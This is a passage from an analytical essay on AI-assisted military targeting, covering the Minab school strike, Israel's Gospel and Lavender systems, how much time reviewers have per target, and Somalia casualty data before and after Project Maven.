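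The role of AI is less certain. Most of what is known comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said. In their account, the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the US company Palantir, included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

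According to 凤凰网, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If the staff relied on Maven for this, they made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes a different failure, citing CNN's sources. They claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings to recheck it for the sake of "expediency". This platform may not be Maven, so both accounts could be true. They point to different remedies, because better alerts might help staff who receive no warning but would do little for people who had already decided to ignore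 them.

As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and none of this had been officially confirmed. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the US midterm elections on 3 November. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

On the evidence so far, the school mainly fits the third of the four ways civilians come to harm, in which they are missing from the data. According to Crust News, a UN mission investigating events in Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds for regarding the attack as an American war crime, and held that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. If CNN's sources are right, some of the people involved chose to accept a known risk of error, which is worse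 than not noticing it. That would still differ from knowingly accepting the deaths of children, which would require someone to have known that the building was a school.

### Why looking longer may not help

An operator who has overlooked a pedestrian can correct the mistake with one glance. A crew with a wrong hypothesis can watch for eight hours and become more confident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this can happen:

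odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

A sign's likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more likely the sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. As an invented example, suppose a white Corolla that has stopped at a suspected compound has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the bomb. Analysts then see four more signs: a winding route, heavy objects that people handle carefully, a motorcycle nearby and a closing gate. If the signs are independent and analysts judge each to be four times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver, the odds rise from 1:99 to 256:99, a probability of 72 per cent.

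But ordinary drivers also make several stops, load heavy objects and park behind gates. If each sign is only 1.2 times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver, the probability that the driver is a bomber is about 2 per cent. Analysts could therefore reach the wrong answer by slightly misjudging four signs, even if they noticed everything on the screen, and more surveillance would give them more signs to misjudge.

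A wrong hypothesis can also undermine the check for bystanders, because looking for civilians near the target gives little protection to civilians who have been mistaken for fighters. In the Gaza case, the state said its forces had looked for uninvolved civilians, found none and therefore expected no collateral damage. The forces had classified the boys as fighters, so they did not count them as civilians at risk. In Uruzgan, the passengers could not count as bystanders once the crew had decided they were Taliban.

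The cases may still exaggerate how often a wrong hypothesis is to blame, because strikes of that kind may be more likely to be investigated. A force that kills an aid worker it mistook for a bomber has an obvious mistake to explain. If a strike kills the intended fighter and a passer-by, the force may be able to record the passer-by's death as collateral damage within its rules, and has less reason to reconstruct where the operator was looking. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, cite the US military's phrase "lawful but awful" for such outcomes. Failures to notice bystanders may therefore be more common than these six cases suggest.

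### How drone images shape what viewers see

Krebs argues, partly on technical grounds, that aerial images help to create mistaken hypotheses. A drone picture covers a limited area for a limited time, and usually has no sound. An infrared sensor can find people in the dark but does not show colour, including the red of a medical emblem. Viewers may not realise that anything is missing.

In January 2009, Israeli soldiers in Gaza ordered about a hundred members of the Al-Samouni family, most of them women and children, into one house. The next morning, five men stepped outside to collect firewood. According to the Israeli military's investigation, people in the war room saw a grainy drone image of the men and mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed 21 people. The image did not show the people inside the house, but the military already knew from its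 ground troops that the family was there.

Krebs also argues that moving pictures are so salient that they draw attention and trust away from reports that arrive as speech or text. John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested this in a simulated emergency, in which participants had to make decisions under pressure using live images as well as spoken and written information. Nearly all of them missed important changes that appeared only in the spoken or written information, and they rarely checked one source against another. In a field experiment by Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet, soldiers on patrol carried a screen showing video from a robot vehicle ahead of them. They responded more slowly to threats than soldiers without the video, and found it harder to divide their attention.

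These experiments are more direct evidence of tunnelling than the investigated strikes, because the experimenters knew exactly what information was available and could check whether people used it. They also suggest a possible reason why the late report in Kabul did not stop the strike, since it reached people who were already watching the car. But the cause may have been something else, such as distrust of the report's source or fear of another bombing.

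Krebs also makes a stronger claim, drawing on critical writers such as Donna Haraway and Derek Gregory. On this view, a drone team searching an area for threats also creates them, by fitting the people on the screen into categories the military chose beforehand, such as fighter or civilian, while the view from above removes details that might have shown otherwise. In Gaza, the team was assigned to watch a compound for Hamas operatives, so anyone who ran into it became a suspect.

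The claim is persuasive about the effect of orders, which also matter in experiments on what people notice. It is less persuasive about drones in particular, because the crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake using radar data, with no aerial picture of the airliner. Krebs argues only that the limits of aerial images are easy to forget, not that forces would do better without them. A force that stopped using drones might know less about who was near a target.

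### How far investigations can reveal attention

Investigators interpret each step of a strike knowing its outcome. Ahmadi's errands look innocent now, but if his car had contained a bomb, the same eight hours would look like patient preparation for an attack, and ignoring the late report would look like good judgement. In the days after the attack, the US military called it a "righteous strike". It changed its view after journalists established who had died, although the drone video was the same.

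Investigators may also have an interest in where they place the blame. After Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people for poor communication, coordination and situation awareness. Blaming individuals can divert attention from whoever designed the process, set the tempo or left a database out of date. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers, which would make any one operator's attention a minor cause.

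Blaming a strike on a perceptual error can also excuse everyone involved. The UN mission that first investigated the Al-Samouni shelling concluded that it was a deliberate attack on civilians. Its head, Richard Goldstone, later accepted that a commander had apparently misread a drone image, and the Israeli military took no legal action against anyone. The misreading explanation may well be correct, but it suited the military, which had offered it, and outsiders had little means of testing it.

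Talbert and Wolfendale object to the idea of the "honest mistake". A drone strike is the work of many people who each know only part of the picture, so perhaps none of them knew civilians would die. If the inquiry stops there, nobody is responsible. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that ignorance is a poor excuse when it comes from an individual or institution having too little concern for the people at risk. They cite the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that civilian killings rose and fell as US rules of engagement and procedures changed. If so, many of these deaths depended on policy as well as on what individual operators noticed.

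A more basic problem is the lack of a comparison group of strikes that hit the right target. If crews explained away contrary evidence in nine out of ten mistaken strikes, but also in nine out of ten correct ones, this could not explain why some strikes went wrong. Krebs, who chose the two most recent well-documented errors from each country, acknowledges that a sample of errors leaves out whatever produced successful decisions.

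Evidence that a suspected threat is harmless is common in war, and believing it can also be fatal. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* did not treat an approaching Iraqi aircraft as a threat until too late, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. The crew of the *Vincennes* knew about that attack when they had to decide whether to fire on the Airbus fourteen months later.

Finally, the records contain little direct evidence of attention. Radio logs show what people said, and recorded video shows where the camera pointed, but neither shows where anyone was looking. By the time witnesses describe what they noticed, days or weeks have passed, they know who died, and they may face punishment. Researchers tracked soldiers' eyes in the Army's checkpoint experiment, but the records released on the Kabul strike do not show where the analysts were looking. Central Command provided these 66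 partly redacted pages after The New York Times sued.

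## What happens to each check when AI produces more targets?

An armed force can attack no faster than its slowest step allows, and for years that step was finding targets. When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to Congress. Software can now search the video and give analysts a list of possible targets. Somebody still has to decide whether each entry is a lawful target and who is near it, so this review becomes the slowest step as the list grows.

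Some officers want to speed up the review as well. In 2021, an Israeli intelligence officer writing under a pen name complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, a US Army commander in Europe, expects a war there could require his side to process more than 1,500 targets a day. In Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026), he called that "beyond the human scope" and named AI and automation as the answer.

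A force with too many targets to review can add reviewers, attack fewer targets or spend less time on each. It can also give part of the review to software, but then people have to check the software's results.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven but does much more than recognise objects in video. It puts intelligence from many sources on one platform, where staff from different commands work on the same targets. US forces use it to host, manage and automate parts of the targeting process, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

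Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but did not say which steps now take seconds. He also said that synchronising targeting in the region had gone from taking weeks to taking hours, so the seconds may refer to moving data between systems and not to anyone's decision. He did not say how long a person spends on each target.

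Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, says that a person always decides whether to use a weapon. He told NOTUS, in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, that systems such as Maven only gather information to help with the decision. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how long the person looks or what they look at before deciding.

Just Security describes a sworn declaration from June 2026 in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven. That work helped send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one target every 173 seconds.

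The 173-second figure doesn't show how long staff reviewed each target, because many people work at once and some of the targets may have been reviewed long before the war. Tollast and colleagues attribute the pace of the opening strikes to decades of accumulated data. Staff can spend a long time checking a target in peacetime, but the check goes out of date, as apparently happened with the school at Minab. Information about a target found on the day of a strike is more likely to be current, but staff have less time to examine it.

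### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known targeting systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests physical objects that may have a military use, and Lavender, which concerns people.

Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said it used AI to select many of them, and that one such system, the Gospel, helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

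Abraham based his account of Lavender on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that in the first weeks the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to find out why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Common Dreams quotes another officer from the same investigation, who spoke of "just a few seconds".

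The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were listed by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch only the women among those 3,700, and would not show who else was in the building.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) is the fullest reply from Israel's armed forces. The IDF calls the claim that these systems select targets autonomously "completely false". Under its rules, the Gospel only suggests where an analyst might look. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The rules also require a separate estimate of civilian harm for each attack. The IDF describes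 Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is never sufficient grounds for an attack. In the IDF's view, both tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The IDF mostly describes its rules, whereas the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war, when practice may have departed from the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and identifies the main issue as what happens after the machine's initial analysis. The IDF has not given its own figure in response to the 20-second claim, but that claim is one anonymous officer's description of a personal habit, not a measured average. It also concerns human targets, so it does not show how long analysts spent on the Gospel's suggestions.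 RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the systems.

### Thirty seconds or thirty minutes

One European general wants to be able to identify 3,000 targets a day, according to RUSI. The time available to check each one is

seconds per target = 86,400 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets per day,

because a day has 86,400 seconds. A single reviewer working without pause would have 28.8 seconds per target. If each target needed a half-hour check, the work would take 1,500 hours a day, so about 63 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times.

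The same calculation works for other rates. The 1,000 in the table is the number of targets that US forces reportedly struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, a figure that RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* repeats. The 500 is the daily average from the Pentagon's sworn declaration.

| Targets per day | Time per target for one reviewer | Reviewers on duty for half-hour checks |
|---|---|---|
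| 3,000 (the general's goal) | 28.8 seconds | 63 |
| 1,500 (Pickler's estimate) | 57.6 seconds | 32 |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 86.4 seconds | 21 |
| 500 (four-day average in Iran) | 172.8 seconds | 11 |

Keeping 63 people on duty around the clock takes a staff of roughly 260 if each works 40 hours a week. If a second person has to repeat every check, the number doubles. Even then, the teams are not large for an armed force that intends to attack on this scale.

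Sixty-three reviewers is also a minimum, because targets do not arrive evenly. Suppose they arrive at random and the checks vary widely in length, with an average of half an hour. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of nearly an hour before a check begins. With 70 reviewers, the wait falls to about a minute. A force with only 63 will often have a backlog, and the easiest way to clear it is to shorten the checks.

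The time spent on each check depends heavily on policy, as Lavender's list of 37,000 people shows. At 20 seconds per person, a hundred analysts could get through the list in about two hours. At half an hour per person, working eight hours a day, they would need just over three weeks. Some of the intelligence would go out of date in that time, but an army that wanted half-hour checks could have done them. If 20 seconds was typical, it reflected what commanders asked for at least as much as what the software made possible.

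The general spoke of identifying targets, and a force may attack only some of those it identifies. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which works on the alliance's future capabilities, wants a system that can reduce 10,000 potential targets to a list of 1,000 priorities. Reviewers could then spend ten times as long on each target. How much this would protect civilians depends partly on whether the ranking accounts for the risk to them, since the most valuable targets may be in the most crowded places.

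### A file instead of a street

A reviewer at a desk often has no live picture, unlike the operator in the village scene. The file may contain a name, a phone number, coordinates and an old satellite image. The reviewer will learn about civilians only if a database lists them, a recent image shows them or a colleague mentions them.

Some targets start with even less information. Direction-finding equipment can locate a radio that may belong to a headquarters or a drone crew, but the signal does not show who lives nearby. Tollast and colleagues conclude that, unless a target is in a remote, unpopulated area, staff will need sensors in the air or in space to make sure a strike does not harm civilians. They expect these sensors to be in high demand. If a drone had to watch each of the general's 3,000 targets for ten minutes, about 21 drones would have to be overhead at all times, not counting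 those flying to and from their targets. Hiring more reviewers would not speed up the checks if they were all waiting for images.

Colleagues can also supply information that the file lacks. Israeli officers told the Guardian that, before the war, several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Anyone involved in that process might have known that a family had moved into a building. A lone reviewer could miss this if it wasn't in the file, however carefully they read it.

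The file may also be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) found that four digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations to inform military action. Reading the file more slowly does little to catch an error that every document in it repeats. The IDF requires an independent examination, but part of that is rechecking the sources behind the machine's suggestion. If those sources leave out a family, the analyst needs another source to find them. The IDF does allow additional sources, and its later estimate of civilian harm is supposed to use all reasonably available information.

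A reviewer's failure is still attentional tunnelling if they could have learned about the civilians by spending the same time differently. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the evidence against a man and never opens a recent picture of his house has tunnelled on the hypothesis that he is a fighter. If no recent picture exists, the problem is missing information. An analyst who could have requested a new picture, but was too intent on clearing the queue to think of it, is closer to Wickens's case of fixation on a task goal.

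The term "attentional tunnelling" fits badly when a reviewer has 20 seconds and instructions to confirm that the target is male. Whoever set the time limit and the instructions made it unlikely that the reviewer would open a picture of the house, even if one was available. Calling this tunnelling would blame the reviewer for someone else's decision.

In some of the attacks Abraham describes, those involved expected civilians to be present. His sources said that the army usually bombed suspects at home at night, with their families present, because the suspects were easier to find there. Anyone who approved such an attack knowing about the family had accepted their deaths. The IDF told the Guardian that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and that it weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

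### Testimony in Congress and plans in Britain

Witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI informs, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was probably the hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, whose witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. According to a summary by the Russian news site Lenta.ru, the report on the hearing warned that AI shortens the path to a strike so much that it becomes hard to tell whether the operator made a meaningful judgement about the target. It also raised the question of whether the operator has enough time, information and authority to choose.

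Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. Sixty-three reviewers would have half an hour per target, but might still have no recent picture. A junior analyst might have the time and the picture and notice a family, but lack the authority to stop the attack. A person may decide every time, as Wittman says, and that decision may still mean little, as the witnesses say.

Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web would connect the armed forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that they can find and strike moving targets quickly. Tollast and colleagues report that slides from an industry event in March 2026 listed "automation by default, human by exception" as one of the system's principles. British policy also calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". The people who will work with the system disagree about how their jobs will change. If "by exception" means a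 person looks only at cases the software flags as unusual, errors of omission become likely, because nothing would prompt anyone to look for civilians missing from the data.

Another principle on the slides was that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards add steps and therefore take time. The objection is mostly right, though software can compare a target with a list of protected sites faster than a person can. The danger is that a force keeps the checks that software can do quickly and drops the slow ones, such as waiting for a new picture or asking someone who knows the area.

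A faster pace of strikes would also change who makes the decisions. British ministers and senior officers have become used to being closely involved in sensitive strikes, which was mostly manageable when planning took weeks or months. With hundreds of strikes a day, Tollast and colleagues expect that mid-level or even junior commanders will have to make most decisions. This would spread the work among more people, so each could spend longer on a target, but they might have less experience and fewer specialists to consult.

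In *Autonomous military targeting*, a report for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans. He also criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether faster checks were failing to spot civilians.

### Does the time saved go into checking?

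The same software could free analysts from watching video for sixteen hours a day and give them more time to ask who lives near a target. It could also gather more information about each site than one person could. Opinio Juris argues that the output of the Gospel and Lavender could be a useful starting point, like that of a specialised search engine, if the IDF employed enough analysts to investigate every suggestion.

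Suppose a team has 100 working hours a day, and each target takes nine hours to find and one hour to check. The team can handle ten targets. If software then does all the finding, the team can use its 100 hours in different ways:

| Targets per day | Time to check each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes |

The software is identical in every row, and the length of each check depends on how many targets the commander chooses to attack. With 100 targets, each gets the same check as before. Only a force that attacks fewer than 100 uses any of the saved time to check more carefully.

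The available evidence suggests forces have mainly used the time saved to attack more targets. In a Guardian report quoted by Arab News, one Israeli officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and that this saved a lot of time. Another recalled constant pressure from above to "bring us more targets". These are a few anonymous accounts from one army early in a war, but RUSI also judged that the evidence pointed to Israel using AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

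Official plans in other countries also emphasise volume. Stanley measured Maven's success in targets struck and time saved. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO, calls for more than ten times the targeting capacity without more human targeting staff. If the same people review ten times as many targets, they have only a tenth as long for each check, unless software takes over part of it or they previously had time to spare.

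The military case for speed is that a missile launcher that escapes during a half-hour check may fire at a city or at friendly troops. Many of the practitioners Tollast and colleagues interviewed doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, often because enemies do not feel bound by the same rules and delay could be dangerous. This argument is strongest for a launcher about to fire and much weaker for targets the army can strike later, such as a building or a man it can find at home every night.

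AI may still lead to better checks in some cases. The IDF says its tools reduce errors, but it has not published error rates from before and after it introduced them. Tollast and colleagues found little detailed public data on whether checks in recent operations were sufficient. Targeting software can include tools for protecting civilians, but it is unclear when, or whether, anyone uses them.

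## Does less human control raise the rate of collateral harm?

A force that uses AI to attack more targets can kill more civilians even if each attack becomes safer. Whether less human control raises collateral harm therefore depends partly on whether one measures harm per attack or in total, and public evidence does not isolate the effect of human control on either measure. The best-known figures come from Somalia and Gaza, where many civilians died while armed forces were using AI, but commanders had also loosened the rules for attacking. People who expect autonomy to reduce harm rely mainly on evidence that humans choose targets badly, and have not yet shown that machines would choose better.

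### Rates and totals

In a hypothetical example, a force carries out 100 strikes in a year and kills 50 civilians, or 0.5 per strike. It then adopts software that finds targets faster and switches to smaller warheads. The next year it carries out 500 strikes and kills 125 civilians. The rate has halved to 0.25 per strike, but the total has more than doubled. To keep the total at 50, the force would have had to cut the rate to 0.1.

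Civilian deaths per intended target killed can change differently from other measures of harm. Suppose the first 100 strikes killed 80 of the intended fighters, and the next 500 killed only 150 because the longer target list included people whom the force could not locate as reliably.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 500 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.5 | 0.25 |
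| Civilian deaths in total | 50 | 125 |
| Civilian deaths per intended target killed | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The force could truthfully report that each strike had become, on average, half as dangerous to civilians, even though it was killing more civilians in total and per enemy killed. The rate per strike is the best guide to how well operators and software check an individual attack, but people who live under the strikes have more reason to care about the total.

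The rate per target also depends heavily on who counts as a fighter. US Africa Command said that a US strike near the Somali town of El Buur on 1 April 2018 killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) recounts. Two of the men were allegedly civilians too. If five people died, the strike killed five fighters and no civilians, three fighters and two civilians, or one fighter and four civilians, depending on which account is right.

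Most counts of civilian deaths combine collateral harm with misidentification, because outside monitors often cannot tell whom a force meant to hit. A rise in these counts could come from bystanders going unnoticed, worse identification of targets, or commanders accepting more deaths.

### What else changes when control does

The expected number of bystanders killed per strike is roughly

deaths per strike = q × (1 − s) × k,

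where q is the chance that a civilian is within reach of the weapon, s is the chance that somebody or something notices and prevents the harm, and k is the average number of deaths if the attack goes ahead. Reducing human control mainly affects s. The density of civilians and the time of day affect q, and the choice of weapon affects k.

Suppose q is 0.1, s is 0.6 and k is 2, so that 0.08 bystanders die per strike. If the force then weakens human checks and s falls to 0.3, the rate rises to 0.14. If it also adopts a warhead that halves k, the rate falls to 0.07. Weakening the checks raises the rate by 75% with either warhead, but anyone comparing the rates before and after both changes would conclude that less human control had made strikes slightly safer.

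Tempo complicates the comparison because it affects both the number of strikes and the time available to notice civilians. Rules of engagement also matter, because noticing a civilian prevents harm only if that civilian's presence is a reason to stop, either under the rules or in the judgment of the person applying them. A commander who raises the number of acceptable deaths makes operators less likely to stop a strike after noticing a civilian, even if they notice just as many.

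When a force adds AI to its targeting, people may still check what the software proposes. A study that compares strikes before and after the change therefore measures the combined effect of the software and everything that came with it, and may provide little evidence of what would happen if nobody had to approve an attack.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to compare strikes with and without AI is a joint analysis by Airwars and The Intercept. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined US strikes in Somalia around December 2017, when the recognition software of Project Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The date comes from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the figures, Airwars documented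 the following strikes and deaths:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The rates per strike are calculated from the other figures. Deaths more than tripled, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate for about 19.

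A single strike that killed 19 civilians would be enough to produce the whole increase in the rate. Strikes can kill many more people than that. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more civilians than Airwars counted in all 217 of these strikes in Somalia. One very deadly strike has less effect on the share of strikes that harmed civilians, but that share could also have risen by chance. If civilians were harmed in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones, a standard test shows that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

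Airwars compiles its records from official statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal military documents, so they include deaths that the military misses or denies. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. Airwars based its estimate on 31 events that the command had confirmed or that at least two credible sources had reported. It had weaker evidence for another 30 alleged events.

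The Somalia analysis appears to include some of those weaker cases. Its minimum counts add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. Its proportions also imply about 40 harmful strikes in those four years, more than the 31 well-supported events Airwars had found for the entire campaign by 2020. Including weaker reports is reasonable where few investigators can travel, but they may become more common when journalists and residents pay more attention to strikes. A different organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, also originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, although Airwars later revised it.

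Amnesty International found credible evidence that five strikes had killed 14 civilians, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. It had examined only a small part of the country, which suggests that many deaths may still be uncounted. The five strikes killed nearly three civilians each on average, but that rate can't be generalised to all strikes because Amnesty investigated attacks it had reason to be concerned about.

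### Looser rules as a rival explanation

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". He said Africa Command then carried out strikes it would not have made before.

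This change could explain a rise in both the number of strikes and the harm per strike. In 2016, an operator who saw a possible bystander had a clear reason to hold fire, but under looser rules the same operator could go ahead. Bot Mutiny reports that the analysis lists the new rules as a factor, along with approval of strikes at lower levels of command and greater use of private contractors.

The timing of the increase also favours this explanation. US forces declared 14 airstrikes in Somalia in 2016, whereas Airwars attributes 64 strikes to them in the two years to December 2017. Airwars includes strikes that the military has not confirmed, but the two counts suggest that much of the increase began before the software arrived.

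Strikes rose sharply again after Trump returned to office and lifted restrictions on attacks outside declared war zones. DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports 124 strikes in 2025, more than under Presidents George W. Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Both surges followed a loosening of the rules, but only the first coincided with Maven's introduction. Between the two surges, civilian harm in Somalia fell considerably from 2020, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, an account of an earlier Airwars report. If Maven's presence had been the main cause of the deaths, we would not expect this fall unless the military had stopped using it there or had learned to use it better.

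Airwars could test the two explanations further by dividing its data into three periods. Strikes before March 2017 had strict rules and no Maven, those from March to December 2017 had looser rules and no Maven, and later strikes had looser rules and Maven. If the harm per strike jumped in the middle period and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it jumped only after December, Maven would be a more likely cause. The published totals combine the first two periods, and even if these were separated, nine months might contain too few strikes for a firm answer. Commanders may also have taken time to act on the looser rules.

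### Not knowing which strikes used AI

The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the later period probably includes strikes with and without the software. The total death toll is therefore consistent with Maven either raising or lowering the number of civilians killed per strike. Suppose Maven contributed to a quarter of the 153 strikes. If the other strikes still killed an average of 0.39 civilians each, those that used Maven must have killed about 0.9 each, more than twice as many. But if looser rules had raised the average to 0.6 in strikes without Maven, the strikes with Maven would have killed only about 0.27 each, fewer than before.

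The strike at El Buur came four months after Maven arrived, and no public record establishes whether the software was involved. Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry that found the attack followed standard operating procedures. The strike killed a woman and a child, so even if the procedures worked as intended, they may have been inadequate, with or without the software.

It is unclear how much weight anyone gave to Maven's output. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Analysts may have ignored software that performed so badly, in which case it could hardly have caused many deaths.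 Or they may have trusted the few detections it made, as the ground commander apparently did at Barisha.

Shabibi reports no evidence in the data that AI reduced harm, a conclusion that is better supported than any claim that AI caused the increase. The data are evidence against the hope that such software protects civilians regardless of the rules a force adopts. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny gives no figures.

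Researchers will find the more recent surge even harder to analyse. In December 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) put the year's total at 106 airstrikes and noted that Africa Command had stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

### The Gaza figures

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that Israeli military data indicated that 83 per cent of the Palestinians Israeli forces had killed in Gaza as of May 2025 were civilians, or about five civilians for every fighter. The figure often appears in arguments about AI because Israeli forces used the Gospel and Lavender on a large scale during the war.

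The civilian share of deaths would rise if a force killed fewer fighters, even if it killed no more civilians, so it does not measure civilian deaths per strike. The Gaza figure also covers everyone Israeli forces killed, including people who died in attacks that did not involve AI, and it depends on the military's records of who was a fighter. The true civilian share is lower than 83 per cent if those records omit unidentified fighters, and higher if they wrongly list civilians as fighters, as Lavender reportedly did in about a tenth of cases.

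The rules changed in Gaza as well. According to a New York Times investigation cited in the Arab Reform Initiative's essay, Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike from 10 to 20, and in individual cases allowed attacks that endangered more than 100 civilians. Under these limits, an officer could have noticed every person in a building and still approved its destruction.

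The essay argues that AI amplified existing failures by producing in a month as many targets as had previously taken a year, not that AI was the cause. This is a plausible explanation for the total harm. If a force attacked every target on a list twelve times as long, its harm per strike would have to fall by about 92 per cent to keep the total from rising. But a longer list need not raise the harm per strike, and nobody knows what Israel would have done without the software. It might have attacked fewer targets, or bombed as heavily with less information about each one.

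Measuring AI's effect on the rate of collateral harm would require comparing similar strikes in the same war, some made with the software and some without. Such comparisons are becoming harder to find. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, which leaves hardly any to compare them with. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) lists overreliance on AI among several failures in the attack on the school at Minab, but a single attack cannot establish a rate.

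### The record of human judgement

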